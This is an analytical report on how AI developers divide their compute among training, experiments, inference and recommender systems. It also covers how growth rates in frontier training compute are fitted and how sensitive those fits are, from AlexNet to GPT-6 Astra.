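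The evidence for commercial demand as an explanation is less direct. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, and note that AlphaStar brought publicity, while OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. Large game-playing projects disappeared after 2019, as one would expect if companies had begun to want a return. But language models pulled ahead before they earned much. By January 2020, Google's chatbot Meena, which was never a product, had already used four times the training compute of the largest vision model. Demand explains the later growth in budgets better than the start of the gap. Revenue also predicts compute poorly across classes of model, since recommender systems earn a great deal but have a single small entry on the list.

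The last explanation is that vision moved into multimodal models. It can't account for 2020 or 2021, when the largest models on the list still handled only text, but it fits the period since GPT-4 well. From July 2024 to September 2025, standalone language models fell behind as standalone vision models had. The training compute record for text-only models didn't change, while the multimodal record grew tenfold, from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶.

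The compute used to train models on images may therefore be higher than ever, even though models classed as vision now account for almost none of the total. If just 1 per cent of Grok 4's training compute was used on images, that would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the compute used to train Movie Gen Video.

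## What AI companies use their chips for

The training runs in a database of models account for only a small part of the work done by the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips operating at the end of 2025 had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 16 million Nvidia H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Training GPT-6 Astra, the largest run on record, took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which all these chips together could perform in roughly two days.

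Some of the remaining capacity goes into training that no database lists. Before a final run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Some runs fail. Developers also need chips for inference, and internet companies need them for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. A list of finished models would omit all of this even if every developer published its training compute, so the shares in the previous section describe final runs, not how companies divide their chips.

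### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from electrical power, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling a few months before. Epoch AI used the known power draw of each type of chip to convert gigawatts into a number of chips and then into H100-equivalents, which gave about 1.7 million. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got 1.6 million.

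The world's total operating compute is less certain than OpenAI's. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were operating and OpenAI had 11 per cent of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were operating and OpenAI had 14 per cent.

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for the five developers thought to have the most compute. They cover research, training and inference together:

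| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

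These add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the five together probably used less than half. That conclusion is not safe, because if the world total were 12 million, the same figures would come to 51 per cent. But slower installation would also lower the numbers for Google and Meta, which are estimated from the chips those companies bought, so the true share would probably still be somewhat under half.

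The evidence for Anthropic is weaker than for OpenAI. The main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. The number is at least plausible, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then.

It is hard to decide how much of Google's compute to count as DeepMind's. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of its computing capacity would go to its cloud business in 2025, and Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go there in 2026. The cloud business rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, but it also runs Google's own Gemini models for paying companies. The cloud share therefore includes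 some of what Epoch AI defines as DeepMind's compute, as well as some of Anthropic's.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI neither paid for them nor controlled them. Including them could raise the total by as much as a quarter. Anthropic's total does include the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models, because Anthropic pays for them.

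### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how likely a person is to watch, click on or buy each of many items, and an app uses the predictions to decide what to show. Only one small recommender appears among the notable models with a compute figure. Yet Google and Meta, which depend on recommenders for their advertising, together own about a third of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that Meta's compute was split about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Half of that is 1.15 million, about as much as Anthropic had in total. Recommenders probably used fewer, because some of the chips were not yet running and Meta had begun to favour frontier AI.

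The same estimates give a rough minimum for Google. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation. About 2 million went to the cloud business, and DeepMind and Google's other internal uses shared the rest. If all of DeepMind's 1.6 million came from the internal half, 0.4 million would be left for everything else, mainly recommenders. If some Gemini work ran in the cloud half, more would be left. Adding about a million for Meta gives 1.4 million, or 9 per cent of the world's operating compute, which is nearly as much as OpenAI used. Google's part of this total could be far off because DeepMind's estimate has a very wide interval, and the total leaves out every other company that runs large recommenders.

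A million H100s at 35 per cent utilisation can perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough to repeat the training of Llama 3.1-405B in about 30 hours. But recommenders could use half of a company's chips without using half of its training compute, because they also need chips for inference, to score candidates whenever someone opens the app. Many recommenders also keep most of their parameters in large tables, with a row of numbers for each user or item, and look up only a few rows for each prediction. The chips then spend much of their time fetching data instead of multiplying.

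Those tables also make it hard for outsiders to estimate a recommender's training compute, because 6ND would greatly overestimate it for a model that uses so few of its parameters at a time. Companies also keep updating their recommenders as new clicks come in, so there is often no single finished run to record. And a company that can test a recommender on its own users has little reason to publish benchmark results, so the model is less likely to count as notable.

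The benefit to the company can still be large. Meta told investors that better AI recommendations explained much of a 5 per cent rise in the time people spent on Facebook over a year, and much of a 30 per cent rise in the time they spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks such improvements could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta. Recommenders fit the idea that compute follows revenue when compute is measured by chips used instead of by listed training runs.

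### Final runs, experiments and inference

OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives the most detailed picture of how a frontier developer divides its compute. OpenAI rented nearly all of its chips at the time, so its cloud bills cover almost all of its compute. In September 2024 it showed investors figures, later reported by journalists, of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Amortization spreads a cost over several years, and OpenAI did not say how many. Epoch AI assumed two, which makes research spending $2 billion and total research and development spending, including training, $5 billion.

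To find out how much of this went into final runs, Epoch AI estimated the training cost of the models that OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, a window chosen to allow for the delay between training and release. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and assumed a run of 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. Adding the other models brings the estimated total for final runs to about $500 million.

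| OpenAI's compute spending, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The exact shares are uncertain because the investor figures included a projection for the last quarter of the year and the two-year amortization is a guess. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact shares. Even if GPT-4.5 had been at the top of all three ranges, it would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the spending on research and development.

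Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later:

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
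|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's high share depends on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent. That figure is too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video experiments.

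These figures are all shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix errors. If OpenAI's final runs got twice as many operations out of each chip-hour as the rest of its research, they would account for 17.5 per cent of the operations, compared with 9.6 per cent of the spending.

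Inference took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that compute spending on research and development would rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, or 55 per cent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. The remaining 45 per cent or so would be inference, up from 26 per cent. Transformer quotes a separate estimate of 44 per cent, though both may rely on the same reports. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the share spent on final training runs may well have fallen while total compute spending rose.

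A company can't simply move its chips from these other uses into one giant run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and to run experiments, which make an expensive run less likely to fail.

GPT-6 Astra came close to that size but took up a smaller share of the fleet. OpenAI pre-trained it on 100,000 Blackwell chips, which equal about 250,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion of about 2.5 H100s per chip. That is about 15 per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its capacity by the time it trained the model.

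Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers for the software to score, and generating synthetic data is inference too, though both are used to train models. Researchers now use finished models in their own work too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A company could count that use as research, because it helps to build the next model, or as inference, because it runs a finished model.

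### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's filing for a public share offering, dated 26 October 2026, gives official figures where earlier estimates relied on leaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, against $2.3 billion a year earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds the ratio of compute to revenue, which fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, which Anthropic added in an amended filing, Epoch AI puts compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. The quarterly amounts follow from these numbers:

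| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.58 |

These totals don't separate training from inference, but revenue can be used to estimate inference roughly, because Anthropic earns it by running models for customers. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute. If each dollar of revenue takes 40 cents of inference compute, inference would have been 27 per cent of that spending, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view that most of the money went to research and training that year. In the third quarter of 2026, inference would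 have been about 68 per cent. The 40 cents is an assumption and probably changes from quarter to quarter, so neither percentage is reliable by itself. But revenue grew so much faster than compute spending that inference almost certainly takes a much larger share than it did in 2025.

Anthropic's stock of chips also grew more slowly in the third quarter than its spending did. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended filing as saying that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. That was about half of the quarter's compute spending. If short-term chips cost twice as much as long-term ones, for example, that half of the spending would have paid for only a third of the chips.

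Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with cheaper dedicated infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, that would last more than 22 years.

H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of inference capacity because they reflect only peak arithmetic speed. A chip that generates text also has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

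### Moving chips between uses

In the largest documented transfer of chips in 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 to another developer, Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than its supply of chips, and it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total compute bill for 2025. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, when $2 had been a typical price. The true rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Its parent company, SpaceX, has made renting out chips part of its business, and Google is also a customer.

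Meta has shifted compute towards frontier AI, though it is unclear how much came from its recommender systems. In late 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute" in an effort to catch up with other developers. Epoch AI considers it plausible that the even split of mid-2025 has since tilted towards frontier AI. But Meta also signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it could give the new lab more compute without taking as much from the recommender systems that bring in its advertising revenue.

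MiniMax sells both language and video models. Denain and Wu estimate that training its video model Hailuo 02 cost about $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million, or about 40 per cent of the company's spending on final training runs in 2025. The Hailuo video business brought in 33 per cent of MiniMax's revenue that year. Denain and Wu consider their estimate reasonable partly because companies tend to spend more on training models that matter more commercially, so it is not fully independent evidence that compute follows revenue. Even if Hailuo 02 cost only $5 million, its share of MiniMax's spending would be much larger than the share that image and video models have in the lists of notable models.

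How OpenAI divides its compute between video and language is far less clear. Epoch AI gives a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for Sora Turbo, the version of its video generator that OpenAI released in December 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 per cent utilisation, that much compute would cost $1.6 million to $160 million, or 0.03 to 3 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute for the year. The top of the range is over 60 times the compute of Movie Gen Video. Adding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to the 2024 list would raise the share of image and video models from 0.4 per cent to about 20 per cent, so their share may be much larger than the published models suggest. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the middle of the range, would raise it to only about 3 per cent.

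Running a video generator also takes chips, but estimates of a company's total compute don't show how many. Epoch AI does not separate video and image generation from other frontier work when it counts the chips a developer uses. If OpenAI moved chips from Sora to a language model, its total in the table of developers would not change.

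## Fitting a growth rate to past training runs

Final training runs use only a small share of the world's AI chips, but the records of them go back furthest, so forecasters fit growth rates to them. The published rates range from less than 1.5 times a year to more than 11. Most of the spread comes from the choice of models and dates.

### How the fit works

An analyst first decides which models to include, such as every notable model, the ten largest at any time, or a single class. The next step is to plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and find the straight line that comes closest to the points:

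log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here t is the date in years and b is the growth rate in OOM a year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. The fitted line minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Taking logarithms turns steady percentage growth into a straight line and keeps a few giant runs from outweighing hundreds of smaller ones in the fit.

Epoch AI fitted such a line to 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025 and found growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 4.3 to 5.2. The headline above the same chart gives 4.4, and Our World in Data gives 4.3, perhaps because the figures come from different versions of the database. Ten years of growth at 4.7 times a year produces a total increase 2.4 times as large as growth at 4.3.

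The line describes the average well but individual models badly. Release date accounts for only 60 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. In 2022 alone, training compute for the listed models ranges from 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a small language model to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Minerva.

Analysts often calculate the interval with the bootstrap, the method used for the 2022 intervals for each class. Software refits the line to many random samples drawn from the list with repeats allowed, each the same size as the list, and the middle 90 per cent of the slopes form the interval. The interval reflects how much the slope depends on which models happened to be on the list, but not errors that all the estimates share or the analyst's choice of what to include.

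The last step is to test whether one straight line is enough. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in a study for Epoch AI, compared it with three alternatives: a line that bends at some date, a line that jumps, and a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so they used a score that penalises extra constants, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

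RSS is the sum of squared distances, n is the number of models, and k is the number of fitted constants. A lower score is better. They used software to find the break date with the lowest score, requiring at least ten models in each segment.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

The best-known early fit is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 blog post widely known as "AI and Compute". Using 15 systems, it found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth by a factor of about 11.5 a year.

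The first and last training runs almost determine the fitted growth rate. From AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, training compute rose by a factor of 300,000. That is 18.2 doublings in just over 60 months, or one every 3.3 months.

The line runs from AlexNet, which classifies photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and the systems between them include speech recognisers and translators. It therefore follows whichever kind of model had the largest training run at the time. OpenAI chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their day and came with enough detail for an estimate. It left the original transformer out of the main analysis because training it took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This selection makes sense for a study of the largest runs, but it means that a single unusually large project can determine where the line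 ends.

OpenAI's rate was about right for its period. Sevilla and colleagues refitted almost the same years in 2022 with 31 models and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. The problem was extrapolating the rate. Within weeks of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could last. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, concluded that it could not last long. OpenAI had warned that past trends can't show when growth will end, though it saw good reasons to expect several more years of it.

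Growth had slowed at about the time of the post, as Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). The compute used in the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A run on OpenAI's trend line would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The gap is wider if the line starts from AlphaGo Zero itself, because doubling every 3.4 months from there gives about 270 times GPT-3's compute by the month GPT-3 came out. By September 2026, that line reaches 4 × 10³² FLOP, some 400,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

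Sevilla and colleagues interpreted the slowdown differently. They split the data into a regular trend and a separate trend of large-scale models that began with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. They found that training compute for 19 large-scale models from 2016 to early 2022 doubled every 10.7 months, a 2.2-fold increase each year. Extrapolated from 6 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022, this trend reaches only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by September 2026, which is much too low, since GPT-4 had already reached that level in March 2023.

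The same few Go programs probably contributed to both errors. They came at the end of OpenAI's data, where they made the fitted line steeper, and near the start of the large-scale series, where they made that series' line flatter.

### The 2024 refit

Sevilla and Roldán had 333 compute estimates for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, more than three times as many as the 2022 paper. They fitted the trend to several groups:

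| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models, recent | from February 2022 | 4.4 | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Top 10 at release | from 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Top 10 at release, without AlphaGo outliers | from about 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
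| Top 10 language models | from about mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9 | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1 | 4.8 to 10.1 |

They recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth and as the starting point for forecasts, before allowing for bottlenecks. The second row shows how little two years of data can establish. Its interval includes both growth of 1.5 times a year, which would mean that scaling had nearly stopped, and 11.8 times a year, which would match OpenAI's 2018 rate.

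Training compute grew 5.3 times a year for the ten largest models and 4.1 times a year for notable models as a whole. Over 14 years, this difference widened the gap between the largest models and the typical notable model by a factor of about 40. A forecast of the largest run should therefore not use the rate for all notable models, even though that rate is based on more data.

The growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. The 2022 paper counted a model as large-scale if its compute was well above the average for models released around the same time. With that definition, the data to May 2024 give a rate of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3. Sevilla and Roldán prefer the top 10 because outliers and small models affect it less. The exact cut-off makes little difference, since every one from the top 5 to the top 20 gives a rate between 5.1 and 5.5.

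For notable models as a whole, none of the more complicated curves clearly beat a straight line. The bend had the better score in 42 per cent of the bootstrap samples and the jump in 46 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss. For the top 10, both beat the straight line in every sample. Growth in the largest runs slowed around 2018, but the size of the slowdown depends on the shape of the break and on two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

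| Growth per year of the top 10 | With the two AlphaGo models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line, 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.3 times |
| After a bend in 2018 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| After a jump in 2018 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The two models don't change the slope of a single line because they date from 2017, close to the middle of the period, and high points in the middle raise the whole line without tilting it. If the line can bend at the start of 2018, the same points are at the end of the first segment and next to the start of the second, so they tilt both, making growth look faster before the break and slower after it.

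Sevilla and Roldán tentatively suggest that before 2018 researchers had been using far less compute than they could have, so they could increase it quickly by adding ordinary GPUs. Under this explanation, growth slowed because training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Others had found the slowdown too. *Summary of Scaling AI*, by the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, describes steep growth for most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s, and links the change to weak demand for the largest models. That link looks less plausible now that so many people pay to use them.

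### Why self-play makes the AlphaGo models outliers

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, so its neural network learned from games it played against itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations to search for good moves, and each simulation required about one forward pass of the network. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, one three-day training run included 4.9 million games.

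If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing them took

4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹² forward passes

Learning took far less compute than playing. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions. Each position took the equivalent of three forward passes, for a total of 4.3 × 10⁹ passes. Playing therefore used over 350 times as much compute as learning. With an image classifier or an ordinary language model, people have already made the data, so nearly all the compute goes into learning from it.

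This probably explains why Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero has fallen so far. The older figure was slightly above GPT-3's compute and about 500 times the present 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Counting only the learning would lower the total by a broadly similar factor. The figure for AlphaGo Master is similarly low, at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI may not have counted every model this way, because AlphaGo Lee, an earlier and weaker version, is still listed at three times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

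With the new figure, compute rose 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months instead of every 3.3. The largest run of the period is now Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, which used 14,000 times AlexNet's compute. That is a doubling every 3.5 months over four years, so OpenAI's fast trend still holds up to GNMT, but there is no longer evidence that growth continued at that pace through 2017.

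Excluding self-play matches the usual practice for synthetic data, which counts only the compute used to train the student model. But this exclusion is difficult to apply to new models. Reinforcement learning for language models also consists largely of generating answers, and an estimate based on chips and time includes all the chips' operations, both for generating data and for training on it. If such training keeps growing, the record will mix two kinds of compute that the AlphaGo correction was meant to separate.

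### What happens when one class catches up

The training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, nearly twice as fast as that of frontier models. No class of model can outgrow the frontier indefinitely, because once its largest model is the largest of any kind, the class and the frontier grow at the same rate.

Suppose the largest run overall grows 5 times a year for seven years. One class starts with a hundredth of the frontier's compute, catches up in three years and then stays level:

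| Year | Frontier | Catching-up class | Growth of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | |
| 1 | 5 | 0.23 | 23 times |
| 2 | 25 | 5.4 | 23 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 23 |
| 4 | 625 | 625 | 5 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 5 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 5 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 78,125 | 5 |

A single line fitted to the eight values for the class gives a growth rate of 9.3 times a year, although the class did not grow at that rate in any year. Extending the line for another three years would overestimate the class's compute by a factor of more than six. More generally, if a class closes a gap of a factor k with the frontier over T years, its average annual growth factor is k^(1/T) times the frontier's.

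The real data look much like this. A single line through the ten largest language models gives growth of 10 times a year, but a line with a bend fits much better. The fitted bend falls in June 2020, within days of GPT-3's release, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after the bend is 5.0 times a year. If the line jumps instead of bending, later growth is 6.7 times a year, and the two versions fit about equally well. Sevilla and Roldán therefore settle on about 5 but don't rule out 7.

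Part of the catch-up comes from the starting date. The language trend begins in June 2017, with the transformer, because only 21 compute estimates were available for earlier language models. That leaves out GNMT, an older design that had reached the frontier nine months earlier with 900 times as much compute as the first transformer. Language models therefore appear to start from a low base. Compute grew by a factor of about 36 a year from the transformer to GPT-3, but by only 2.9 a year from GNMT to GPT-3.

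A changing mix of classes can also steepen the trend for all notable models. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 4 each year in two classes, and one class always uses 100 times as much as the other. If the larger class goes from 20 to 80 per cent of the list over ten years, the average logarithm of compute rises by an extra 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 OOM. The combined trend is growth by a factor of 5.3 each year, faster than either class. Epoch AI's list has shifted in a similar way. Vision models made up 15 of its 18 entries from 2010 to 2012, while 21 of its 22 entries from 2025 have the language label.

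The rules for including notable models bias the fit in the same direction. A cheap model usually needs years to collect enough citations, whereas an expensive one can qualify immediately on cost, so small models are probably underrepresented among the newest entries. Fitting each class separately avoids the first problem but not this one. It also leaves fewer models in each fit, so the intervals can be very wide, as for games in the 2022 data.

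### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

Sevilla and Roldán checked their rate by starting from GPT-3 and asking what it would have predicted for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest models known in May 2024. At 4 to 5 times a year, both land close to the estimates. The table repeats the calculation from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and extends it to GPT-6 Astra:

| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
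|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9 times | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁸ |
| **Estimated compute** | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

The accurate results for GPT-4 and Gemini are weaker evidence for the rate of 4 to 5 than they seem, because both models were in the data used to fit it. Sevilla and Roldán acknowledge this and also give the rates that a forecaster could have fitted by June 2020, which were 3.2 times a year for notable models (first row) and 6.9 for the top 10 (fourth row). The two resulting forecasts for GPT-4 differ by a factor of nearly 9, with the true value between them. For Astra, they differ by a factor of more than 100, and the lower one is half the estimate while the higher one is 60 times too large. The top 10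 best represented the frontier but gave by far the worse forecast, since its rate still reflected the fast growth before 2018.

Astra is a fairer test of the 4-to-5 rate because it came out more than two years after the study. Its training compute was half the amount projected at 4 times a year and an eighth of the amount projected at 5. From GPT-3 to Astra, compute grew about 3.6 times a year.

Yet Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. This rate is for the five largest models at any time instead of the single largest, but that explains little of the difference. The geometric mean of training compute for the five largest language models on the list was 8.5 × 10²² FLOP at the end of 2020 and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2025, growth of 5.0 times a year. If Astra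 is the only later model to enter the top five, growth from the end of 2020 to September 2026 falls to 4.2 times a year.

The growth rate of 5 times a year therefore seems to describe the period up to 2025. The page that gives the interval still names Grok 4 as the largest known run. *Trends in AI* says that compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at that rate. Counted from the start of 2020, those 5.7 years end in the autumn of 2025.

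### How much the endpoints matter

A growth rate from two models depends heavily on which two. Each of the models below had the highest compute on record when it came out:

| Growth per year | to GPT-4 (March 2023) | to Grok 4 (July 2025) | to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| from T5-11B (October 2019) | 6.7 times | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| from GPT-3 (May 2020) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| from PaLM (April 2022) | 9.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
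| from GPT-4 (March 2023) | | 3.9 | 3.0 |

GPT-3 was nearly three times as large as any run before it, so starting there makes later growth look slow. The values in every row also fall from left to right. The record for training compute rose only 1.9-fold in the 14 months from Grok 4 to Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in that period, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

A regression reduces this problem because it also uses the models in between. Epoch AI lists ten successive record-holders from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and a line fitted through them gives growth of 4.8 times a year (90 per cent interval 3.8 to 6.0). Adding Astra lowers the result to 4.3 (3.6 to 5.2). This is higher than the 3.6 calculated from GPT-3 and Astra alone, because GPT-3 lies above the fitted line and Astra below it. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because each record-holder must exceed the one before, so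 the points are not independent.

A forecaster who fitted that line after Grok 4 would have predicted 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, with a 90 per cent range for a single new record of about 7 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁸. Astra, at 9.4 × 10²⁶, falls just inside that range. Astra alone therefore doesn't prove that growth has slowed, but it fell short of the prediction by more than a record typically misses it.

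### Errors and missing models

Mistakes in the compute estimates affect a growth rate less than they affect the estimates themselves. If every figure were too high by the same factor, the line would move up and its slope would stay the same. An error in only the last model changes the slope, but the error shrinks with the length of the period. An error of a factor f over T years changes the growth rate by a factor of f^(1/T). Between GPT-3 and Astra, T is 6.27 years:

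| Error in Astra's estimate, either way | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| none | 3.6 times |
| factor of 3 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| factor of 10 | 2.5 to 5.2 |
| factor of 31 | 2.1 to 6.2 |

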